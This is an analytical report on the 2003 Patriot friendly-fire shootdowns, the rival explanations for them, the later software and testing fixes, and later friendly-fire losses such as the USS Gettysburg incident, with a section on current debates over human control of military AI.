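Ding thinks both schools start too late, because they study how soldiers use a weapon after the military has bought it. He argues that the decisive errors happen earlier, in what he calls the software development lifecycle. Defence software has usually followed a "waterfall" model, in which officials set the requirements and a contractor then designs, builds and tests the product. Soldiers have little say until the end, when changing the basic design is slow and expensive. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps that placed 70 to 90 percent of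 safety-relevant decisions in the concept stage.

This can cause accidents in several ways. Operators may get confusing controls, designers may not learn how soldiers will use the system, and known hazards may stay in place because it is too late to remove them. For example, in 1991 a Patriot battery failed to stop a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A timing error in the software made tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but did not treat it as urgent because they assumed crews would not run the computer for so long without restarting it.

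Ding traces the 2003 shootdowns to 1985, when Raytheon won a contract to modernise Patriot's software. He argues that the contractor met its technical requirements and left operators to handle whatever the software could not, and that nobody tested whether they could do so until it was too late to change the design. In an interview, Hawley told him that one early interface was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway, having already paid for it.

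UPI reported a similar problem with Patriot's hardware. Crews sometimes kicked and damaged the IFF processor, which sat at the base of the radar truck's panel. The Army issued a flier to warn them to keep their feet away.

Ding concedes that the theory of normal accidents fits the F/A-18 shootdown better than the Tornado shootdown. He accepts Postol's explanation that nearby Patriot radars created false missile tracks, and thinks developers would have struggled to discover this in advance. He adds that false tracks played no part in the Tornado shootdown or the F-16 incident. His concession is fair but may concede too much, because crews in Kuwait had been reporting false tracks since before the invasion, so the tracks were no surprise by 2 April. But nobody seems to have foreseen how a false track would combine with automatic mode and an order to ready the launchers.

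Ding's argument about the Tornado has several weaknesses. He sensibly says that strong evidence for his theory would be a known fault that was rooted in how the software was developed and that more training could not have addressed. The misclassification problem does not clearly meet this test. Hawley and Scharre both complained that training left it out, which suggests that training could have helped. A crew that knew the symbol might be wrong would have had a reason to wait. Ding replies that even experienced operators would have had too little time and information, citing the British inquiry. But that inquiry listed training among the causes and thought that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited.

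Ding also treats identification as central to the case and describes the faulty IFF as Raytheon's technology. In 2005, the Defense Science Board criticised Mode 4 IFF across the forces. In the Tornado shootdown, the battery's Mode 4 interrogator worked and the equipment that failed was on the British aircraft, so Patriot's software contracts cannot explain that failure.

The broad missile criteria are better evidence for Ding, because engineers had built a general rule into the system years before anyone knew where it would be used. Ding argues that earlier feedback from operators could have shown designers the need for criteria that units could adapt to local threats. But if McCarthy is right that a battalion could narrow the criteria during a deployment, Patriot already had this feature, and the Army's failure to use it would be a failure of training and preparation more than of software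 design.

The developers had paid some attention to users. From the mid-1980s the Army had a programme called MANPRINT to fit equipment to the soldiers who would use it, and Hawley reviewed its work on Patriot. MANPRINT staff relied heavily on questionnaires and interviews with expert users. They looked at displays and symbols but missed the larger change in the operator's job, from controlling the system to supervising it. When tests revealed problems with human performance, officials tended to call them isolated training issues to fix later, and mostly never fixed them. Soldiers who don't yet understand a new function may not know what to complain about, so consulting them earlier would have helped only if someone had also tested them in difficult situations.

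Much of Ding's evidence comes from Hawley. On how the Army and Raytheon developed Patriot, Ding cites six sources in a row, and five are Hawley's publications or the interview with him. The sixth is a General Accounting Office finding that the Army went ahead with production despite major problems in tests, which Ding dates to 1983, before Patriot entered service. Some phrases that Ding credits to Hawley's 2017 essay appear in the 2007 report. Ding cites Scharre and Bode and Watts on other points, but they also drew on Hawley. The British inquiry and the Defense Science Board are more independent, but in their published summaries they criticise Patriot's criteria, training and operation without attributing these faults to the waterfall model.

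None of this makes Ding wrong. Hawley saw Patriot's development at first hand, and in his 2017 essay he also blames the "irreversible waterfall". But the agreement between Ding and Hawley is not independent confirmation. Hawley also gives the other two explanations in that essay, calling the shootdowns normal accidents and faulting Patriot units for falling short of high reliability.

### What each explanation would have changed

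| Explanation | What should reduce the danger | Evidence from Patriot in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal accidents | More slack, a simpler design, or not using the system | No more launches after the Air Force withdrew permission to fire |
| High reliability | Expert crews who question the display and share near misses | Alpha Battery held its fire |
| Software acquisition | Involving operators while engineers can still change the design | No direct test |

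Perrow advised trying harder to reduce failures in systems with catastrophic potential, but he thought this would not be enough for some of them. For those, as Scharre quotes him, people must "live and die with their risks, shut them down, or radically redesign them". Joseph Cirincione, who had led a congressional study of Patriot after the 1991 war, told the Los Angeles Times that the Army should have stood the system down after the first shootdown until it knew the cause. That would have saved White, but it would also have left troops and cities exposed while Iraq still had missiles to fire, and the commanders could not have known how few would come. An unnamed Pentagon official suggested to UPI the less drastic measure of setting up the system so that no aircraft could be a target, which would have worked only if Patriot could recognize aircraft.

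The high-reliability approach predicts that better crews will make fewer mistakes with the same equipment. Alpha's restraint fits this prediction, but it is weak evidence because Alpha was only one battery and had more time to decide. A proper test would compare crews with different levels of experience on the same ambiguous tracks.

Ding's evidence that earlier feedback prevents accidents comes from the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. The US Air Force scheduled flights with software from Kessel Run, its own development unit, which worked closely with users. When the number of flights overloaded the program, the team fixed it within 12 hours. Ding acknowledges that this was a single mission and that the consequences of failure were different. Users can also see a scheduling program slow down, while a fault in Patriot's classification may stay hidden until a missile launches.

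Raytheon had one chance for quick feedback because it had staff in Kuwait who knew about the false tracks, but no fix is known to have been made before the F/A-18 was shot down. This supports Ding's point that a system built in long stages is hard to correct in the field, though it also shows that talking to users does not help if engineers cannot find the fault.

These explanations can all be partly right. SpaceNews reported that the Defense Science Board considered friendly-fire accidents likely in skies as crowded as Iraq's but still wanted the Pentagon to do more to limit them. Some risk would have remained after every reasonable repair, but that does not excuse leaving known problems unfixed.

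### The case in current arguments over military AI

In 2026 writers on military policy were still using the shootdowns as a warning. CAPSS (2026), an Indian research centre, opened an August paper with the Tornado and a Patriot platoon leader's complaint that "all it trains you to do is just react". The record supports this use of the case, because the British board and the American investigators both criticised the training.

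*Hands on the Trigger*, ARI's April 2026 paper, argues more ambitiously that Congress should require at least five seconds for a human decision before a weapon kills autonomously. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt. ARI bases the figure partly on a laboratory study of how quickly drivers in automated cars take in a traffic situation. Drivers understood very little in under three seconds and gained little more understanding after about seven.

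The Tornado shootdown does not support this proposal well. ARI writes that the operator had "less than ten seconds from detection to kinetic contact" and cites Hawley's 2017 essay. The figure appears in Hawley's 2007 report, where it describes the time for deciding, not the whole engagement. The British inquiry put the decision time at about one minute, or 12 times ARI's five-second minimum, and even ten seconds would be twice the minimum. According to the best evidence, a person also approved the shot, so the engagement was not autonomous. The case supports ARI's more modest point that operators need not only time but also training, useful displays and commanders who expect them to question the machine.

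ARI presents the F/A-18 shootdown as an example of a human approving a machine's decision, but that better describes the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, which ARI quotes, the tactical director did not mean to approve a shot. A compulsory pause between readying the launchers and firing, with a clear warning, might have given someone time to stop the launch or look up the target's speed. This is the best support in the Patriot record for a minimum delay. But defence against ballistic missiles is an obvious candidate for ARI's exemption, so the rule might not have applied to Patriot.

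ARI also contrasts older weapons with modern machine learning. Patriot followed rules that engineers had written, so in principle they could trace why it had produced a given result, which may not be possible with a trained model. The distinction is sound, but it was little help in the F/A-18 case. The battalion's data recorders reportedly did not work, and the public accounts still disagree about whether the computer mislabelled a real jet or followed a false track. If investigators could not settle this for software with written rules, they would probably find it harder with a trained model.

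## Repairs to Patriot and later friendly-fire losses

Within days of Nathan White's death, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its permission. The Army changed its software, procedures and training more slowly, and the Pentagon's test office reported on the results for years afterwards.

### Permission to fire

Hawley wrote in 2017 that limits similar to the wartime restriction were still in place and that the Air Force kept authority over every Patriot shot.

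Under this rule, a crew that cannot get an answer must hold its fire. The crew that shot down the Tornado had only a relayed radio link and about a minute to decide, so it probably could not have got permission in time, and the Tornado would have landed even though no one had recognised it.

The same crew would also have had to hold its fire against a real missile, so the rule is easiest to keep when few missiles are flying. Against a large salvo, commanders would have to authorize fire in advance, for example by letting crews engage any ballistic missile heading for a defended city. Friendly aircraft would then depend again on Patriot's ability to tell them from missiles.

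The Army also changed the steps between detection and launch to give more oversight of the decision to engage, according to Hawley. Hawley does not say who provides this oversight or what information they have, and its value depends on both. A second person looking at the same symbol adds little. The standby order of 2003 was an attempt to get a second look, and it ended in a launch that the officer may not have intended.

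### Changes the Defense Science Board wanted

SpaceNews reported that the Defense Science Board had concluded that the military gave Patriot too much autonomy in Iraq and that the troops operating it should have had a larger part in choosing targets. The board's other main criticisms were of Mode 4 and the failure of air defence systems to share what they detected.

| The board's concern | Later change | Result so far |
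|---|---|---|
| Mode 4 IFF performed poorly | Mode 5 replaced it | Testers still found faults in Patriot's Mode 5 equipment in 2013 |
| Systems did not share or match tracks | A new Army command network | Successful intercept tests with Patriot missiles and a new radar |
| Operators had too small a role | An extra check, and training in how to question the display | The test office kept finding the training inadequate |

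The board also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. Hawley does not mention them in describing the changes, perhaps because airspace planners, not the Army's Patriot branch, set the corridors.

The Air Force's restriction only partly addressed the board's concern about autonomy. It put a person back in charge of firing, but that person sat in a headquarters, and the board wanted the operators to do more. Headquarters staff usually know more about friendly flights, while the crew has the detailed track data, such as the speed reading that nobody checked before the missiles hit White's jet. A sound decision would use both kinds of information, which requires the data links that the board had found missing.

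### New software and new lessons

The Army issues Patriot software in large releases called Post Deployment Builds, or PDBs. According to Shephard Media's *US successfully tests Patriot system*, PDB-8 was meant to make Patriot better at telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones and easier for soldiers to operate. Its main operational test ended in November 2017. More than 14 years after the shootdowns, the Army still thought that Patriot's aircraft identification and controls needed work.

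Hawley thinks the Army's most important change was to accept that Patriot is not always right. Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 to the training. They also taught crews how to query the system to confirm or reject its classification of a track, a skill Echo Battery's crew had needed.

But the Army did not make individual or unit training much longer. Most of the changes were additions to an older curriculum, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Hawley writes that the Army had not adopted the new approaches to training that people had recommended.

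### What the tests could find

In 2004 the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E) wrote that the PAC-3's operational tests and the Iraq war had both revealed "significant problems" with Patriot, which the programme office was addressing. *Phased Array Tracking Radar Interception on Target (PATRIOT)/Medium Extended Air Defense System*, the DOT&E report, does not list the problems. DOT&E also wrote that the testers had not yet received enough data from the war to evaluate Patriot's performance in combat.

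According to the same report, the earlier tests had a serious gap because they could cover only one battery at a time. Testers had only one flight mission simulator, a device that feeds artificial targets into real Patriot equipment. Testing a single battery could not have reproduced how two batteries and a command post reinforced one another's mistake in the F/A-18 shootdown.

DOT&E recommended one or two more simulators. It also wanted the Army to test Patriot in joint exercises, among many types of aircraft, sensors and weapons. A year later, DOT&E's *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)* added that the simulations should have a realistic number of targets and include friendly aircraft.

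Small tests can easily miss rare errors. Suppose the software mistakes one friendly track in 1,000 for a missile. A test with 100 friendly tracks would miss the fault about 90 percent of the time (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905). To have a 95 percent chance of seeing the error at least once, testers would need about 3,000 friendly tracks. Flying that many jets past a battery would be impractical, but a simulator could generate the tracks, provided its aircraft behaved like real ones.

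The second simulator took years to arrive. DOT&E reported that testers still had only one for PDB-6, which ruled out a robust test of a whole battalion, and expected two by 2008. DOT&E later reported that the Army had acquired the second and planned to use both in 2009 to feed simulated targets to two batteries while real friendly aircraft flew nearby.

That report also called Patriot's performance against anti-radiation missiles uncertain, because there was too little data on whether its interceptors would destroy them. This weakens the case for the broad classification rule that misidentified the Tornado. A broad rule protects a battery only if the battery can destroy the missiles, but it endangers friendly aircraft either way.

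The Army was even slower to act on the joint exercises. In 2013, nine years after first asking for them, DOT&E listed them among the recommendations the Army had yet to carry out. Patriot took part in a joint test of Mode 5 that June, but DOT&E evidently did not think this was enough.

| Software | Public result of the operational test | Training for complex engagements |
|---|---|---|
| PDB-6 | One simulator, so no robust battalion-level test | Inadequate |
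| PDB-6.5 | Performance against aircraft could not be determined | Inadequate |
| PDB-7 | Better than PDB-6.5 against some threats, worse against others | Inadequate |
| PDB-8 | Engaged all five targets successfully | Inadequate |

After the PDB-6.5 test, DOT&E wrote that Patriot's complexity "has exceeded the current operator capabilities and training". The programme's managers had not run the simulations needed to judge how well Patriot's interceptors would destroy aircraft, cruise missiles and drones.

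The PDB-7 test ran from May 2012 to January 2013. DOT&E reported that before it began, the Army moved many of the test unit's experienced operators to units about to deploy, so the crews may have done worse than an average unit would have. But Hawley describes such moves as routine, and a real battery could lose its experienced operators in the same way. The Army also had not thoroughly examined its operating procedures before the test, and the procedures it chose made Patriot perform worse against some threats.

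PDB-8 did better against its targets, but DOT&E found the training inadequate for the fourth release in a row. The five successful engagements show that Patriot could hit test targets, but they do not measure how often it would fire at friendly aircraft. According to DOT&E, the full results went into a classified report in April 2018, so outsiders cannot tell whether PDB-8 improved recognition of friendly aircraft.

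The test office has publicly criticized training for "complex" engagements in general. A crew might struggle against a mixed attack of cruise and ballistic missiles and still be unlikely to shoot down a friendly jet, so this criticism is only indirect evidence about friendly fire.

### Corrected or still occurring?

Scharre wrote in 2016 that the problems behind the shootdowns had been corrected. A year later, Hawley wrote that incidents "of the sort that occurred" in Iraq still happened when the Army tested new Patriot software. They were most common when a test departed from its script and operators faced a situation they had not trained for.

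Both could be right if Scharre meant particular faults and Hawley meant a kind of error. Even if the Army narrowed the anti-radiation missile criteria, changed how the software matches tracks and stopped combining standby launchers with automatic mode, a crew facing a new ambiguity could still have believed a wrong symbol.

Hawley's account deserves more weight on the broader question of whether the danger had gone, given his long work on Patriot and the test office's repeated findings on training. But he does not say how many incidents there were, when they happened, or what Patriot misidentified and as what. His sentence therefore does not show whether Patriot could still mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, as it did with the Tornado.

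### A new radar and a new network

The Army is replacing the radar Patriot used in 2003. In 2014 DOT&E reported that the radar was still less reliable than the Army required and that its replacement would not arrive until after the next operational test. That replacement, the Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor (LTAMDS), passed Milestone C, the Pentagon's approval to start production, in April 2025. DOT&E's *Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor (LTAMDS)* adds that the Army planned more operational testing in fiscal year 2026, after which DOT&E would write a classified report to inform the decision on sending the radars to Guam. Its report on the prototypes is also classified.

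The new command network, the Integrated Air and Missile Defense Battle Command System (IBCS), is meant to let one command post use several radars and launchers together, whereas an older Patriot battery relied on its own radar. In *Army Conducts Another Successful Patriot-LTAMDS-IBCS Air And Missile Defense Test*, Defense Daily reported two flight tests on 6 December, evidently in 2024, in which an Army battalion used IBCS to connect the new radar with PAC-3 interceptors. The Army called the tests successful.

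IBCS addresses the board's complaint about shared information more directly than any of the earlier repairs. A second radar viewing the same jet from another direction could expose a false track, because false tracks caused by interference would usually appear in different places on the two radars. A battery's wait for its own radios would also matter less if every command post received data from neighbouring batteries.

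A network can also spread a mistake, as the link between the first battery and the command post did at Karbala. If several radars feed one track and one program labels it, every crew on the network will see the same label, right or wrong. IBCS would then make errors caused by a poor radar picture less likely, but an error in the classification software could reach more batteries at once. The two intercepts in December do not show how IBCS behaves among large numbers of friendly aircraft. Finding out would require tests like the ones the office began requesting in 2004.

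Hawley saw another reason for caution. In 2017 he wrote that the programmes developing Patriot's successors were following the same "irreversible waterfall" as Patriot.

### Later losses

US forces have lost at least five more aircraft to friendly fire since late 2024. Whether these losses are evidence that the 2003 error has recurred depends mainly on whether a classification rule shared by many weapons was at fault.

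| Date | Aircraft lost | Who fired | Was a shared classification rule at fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | US Navy F/A-18F | The cruiser USS Gettysburg | No sign of one, though ships shared an IFF software fault |
| March 2026 | Three US Air Force F-15Es | Kuwaiti forces, reportedly one F/A-18 | Unlikely if a fighter pilot fired |
| December 2026 | US Air Force F-16 | Another US aircraft, reportedly an F-16 | Unknown |

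### USS Gettysburg

The cruiser Gettysburg was the air defence command ship for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman's group, which was fighting Houthi forces from the Red Sea. At about 23:25 GMT on 21 December 2024 (22 December local time), Gettysburg fired at two of the carrier's F/A-18 Super Hornets as they came back to land. The Navy released a 152-page investigation a year later. It is far more detailed than anything public on the Patriot shootdowns, although the Navy blacked out many of the conclusions.

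The two ships had little practice together. Gettysburg had been with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had returned to the Red Sea three days before the shootdown, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Its crew took no part in planning the strikes on Yemen that the carrier launched that evening. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the air wing had a plan for defending the group during the strikes, but the air and missile defence commander had not fully approved it and some units never received it.

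After the strikes began at about 5 p.m., the Link 16 data network failed for roughly three hours. The Houthis responded sooner than expected with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles, and commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded Gettysburg, told investigators that the change surprised him and that he had called his superiors to object.

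By the time the jets came back, Gettysburg had lost track of them. Some radio messages went unacknowledged, and people aboard the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. The system showed the two Super Hornets as "unknown" instead of "friendly". The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. An E-2D early-warning aircraft overhead might have supplied the missing information, but its radar was having problems.

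Gettysburg's crew mistook the first jet, which was carrying fuel for other aircraft, for a cruise missile. The jet's pilot and weapon systems officer watched the cruiser's missile climb and assumed it was meant for a drone. They ejected when it turned towards them, and both survived. The crew of the second jet saw the explosion, then saw another missile leave the ship and turn towards them. The pilot lit the afterburners, and both men were ready to eject, but the missile's motor burned out and it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. Gettysburg's crew had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

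The carrier group's military lawyer was the first on its staff to notice the mistake, when friendly symbols appeared where the display had shown a missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. By the second crew's account, the missile fired at them left the ship after the first had exploded, so a quick order might have prevented the second launch, though it would have come too late for the first jet.

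#### The identification fault

Gettysburg's IFF equipment had been failing on and off for weeks. It sometimes showed out-of-date replies or no Mode 5 replies, and sometimes failed to match replies with the tracks shared between ships. The crew had not properly reported these faults up the chain of command, and the people on duty that night did not know the system was not working. Air Force Times quotes the investigation as blaming "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were in order.

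That false belief leads an operator to give too much weight to a missing reply. In the invented figures used earlier, a missile never replies and a friendly aircraft fails to reply 5 percent of the time, so silence multiplies the odds that the contact is a missile rather than a friend by 20. If the ship's own equipment is dead, it receives no replies from friends either, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and silence is not evidence either way. If the equipment works half the time, friends appear silent 52.5 percent of the time and the ratio is about 1.9. An operator who thinks the equipment is working will still use a factor of 20.

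The faults that investigators described here were on the side that fired, unlike the Tornado's fault. The newer Mode 5 did not help a crew whose display failed to show the replies.

#### A fault in many ships

A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and existed "across the board" in ships with the Aegis combat system, according to TWZ. More than 30 surface warships had taken part in the fighting. After the shootdown, the Navy spent over $55 million correcting Aegis faults and started 15 training initiatives.

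This is stronger evidence of a fault shared across a fleet than anything published about Patriot, because an official described the fault as fleet-wide. But the fault was in identification. The published accounts describe people deciding that a track was a missile, and they mention no fixed rule like the one that labelled the Tornado a missile. The other conditions were specific to Gettysburg, which had spent little time with the carrier, had Link 16 failures, and regained its radar coverage late. Another ship with the same software might have had good links and a crew who knew where the jets were.

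The investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was "neither responsible nor prudent", given everything available to him, and that the equipment did not excuse it. They also concluded that people at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. The Navy relieved Hodges of command in January 2025. Officials said they had taken other action but would not make it public.

The Navy's short public summary, in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, weak backup aboard the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group. It leaves out IFF, Link 16 and the Aegis software, so someone who read only the summary would think the failure was purely human. Central Command's 2004 announcement on the Tornado similarly left out Patriot's own weaknesses.

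The most useful lesson for Patriot is that human approval can fail as a safeguard. On Gettysburg, a captain with a full team around him approved the shots, but they lacked the information to catch the machine's mistake. The Army's extra check and the Air Force's control over permission to fire both rely on a person catching such mistakes.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Just after 7 a.m. Kuwaiti time on 2 March, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. The US Central Command statement *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones.

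Early suspicion fell on Kuwait's Patriot batteries. New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* quoted a retired service member who was puzzled that the incident could have happened, since Americans help allies operate and maintain systems as complex as Patriot.

Evidence soon pointed instead to a Kuwaiti F/A-18, which The Wall Street Journal blamed, citing three people familiar with initial reports (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident*, The Aviationist, 2026). *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (Newdick, 2026) describes a video, filmed by people in the street, of an engagement between aircraft in a clear sky. Janes cautioned that nobody had corroborated the claim that a single fighter shot down all three. It also reported that airmen who said they had bombed a camp in northern Kuwait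 gave a similar account, but they could have got it from the press.

Central Command's wording fits either version, because fighters can be part of a country's air defences. Central Command promised more information after an investigation. In October, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) still listed the three jets as lost to friendly fire, based on the March statement, and gave no cause.

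A fighter is the more likely explanation for the losses in Kuwait, and if so, they are not evidence about Patriot's software. They do bear on Scharre's argument about human variety, because a single pilot who misjudges a formation can repeat the error against each aircraft in it. Three losses in one engagement would then count as one failure of identification.

### The Strait of Hormuz and a Ukrainian allegation

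Even less is known about the F-16 lost near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. *US Fighter Accidentally Shot Down F-16 Near Iran, Pentagon Says* (Gordon, 2026) cites people familiar with the incident as saying that the other fighter involved was believed to be an F-16 too, and that both were defending ships and US forces against Iranian missiles and drones. Central Command has opened a full investigation. Slayton said it was unclear whether anything had hit the jet directly before the pilot ejected.

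Two days later the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, announced that the department would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting" (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). The new term could describe a wrong classification, a failed identification or a bad decision to fire, so it does not distinguish between them.

In August 2024, a Ukrainian F-16 crashed during a large Russian air attack, killing its pilot. Mariana Bezuhla, a member of Ukraine's parliament, alleged that a Patriot had shot it down because units had failed to coordinate. Her allegation alone cannot establish which weapon was responsible. Even if she was right, poor coordination is a different fault from a computer misclassifying an aircraft as a missile. A crew defending against aircraft could have fired at the jet knowing it was an aircraft.

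### How long a clean record would have to be

None of the three American cases shows Patriot repeating its 2003 error. This is weak evidence that the repairs worked, because friendly-fire shootdowns are rare.

If the repairs had achieved nothing and the rate were still two shootdowns per 41,000 flights, another 41,000 flights would pass without a shootdown about 14 percent of the time (e^−2 ≈ 0.135), assuming shootdowns are independent. It would take about 61,000 flights without a shootdown to bring that chance down to 5 percent. If the rate were instead at the low end of the 95 percent range for 2003, about a quarter of a shootdown per 41,000 flights, it would take roughly half a million.

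Those flights would have to pass batteries that were as free to fire as the ones in Iraq. When a Patriot crew must ask the Air Force before firing, a jet is safer even if the software still shows it as a missile, so a clean record under that rule is partly due to the rule. Counting how often the software shows aircraft as missiles would reveal more than counting shootdowns, because the error can occur many times before anyone fires. Patriot's operational tests produce counts of these errors, but the detailed results are classified.
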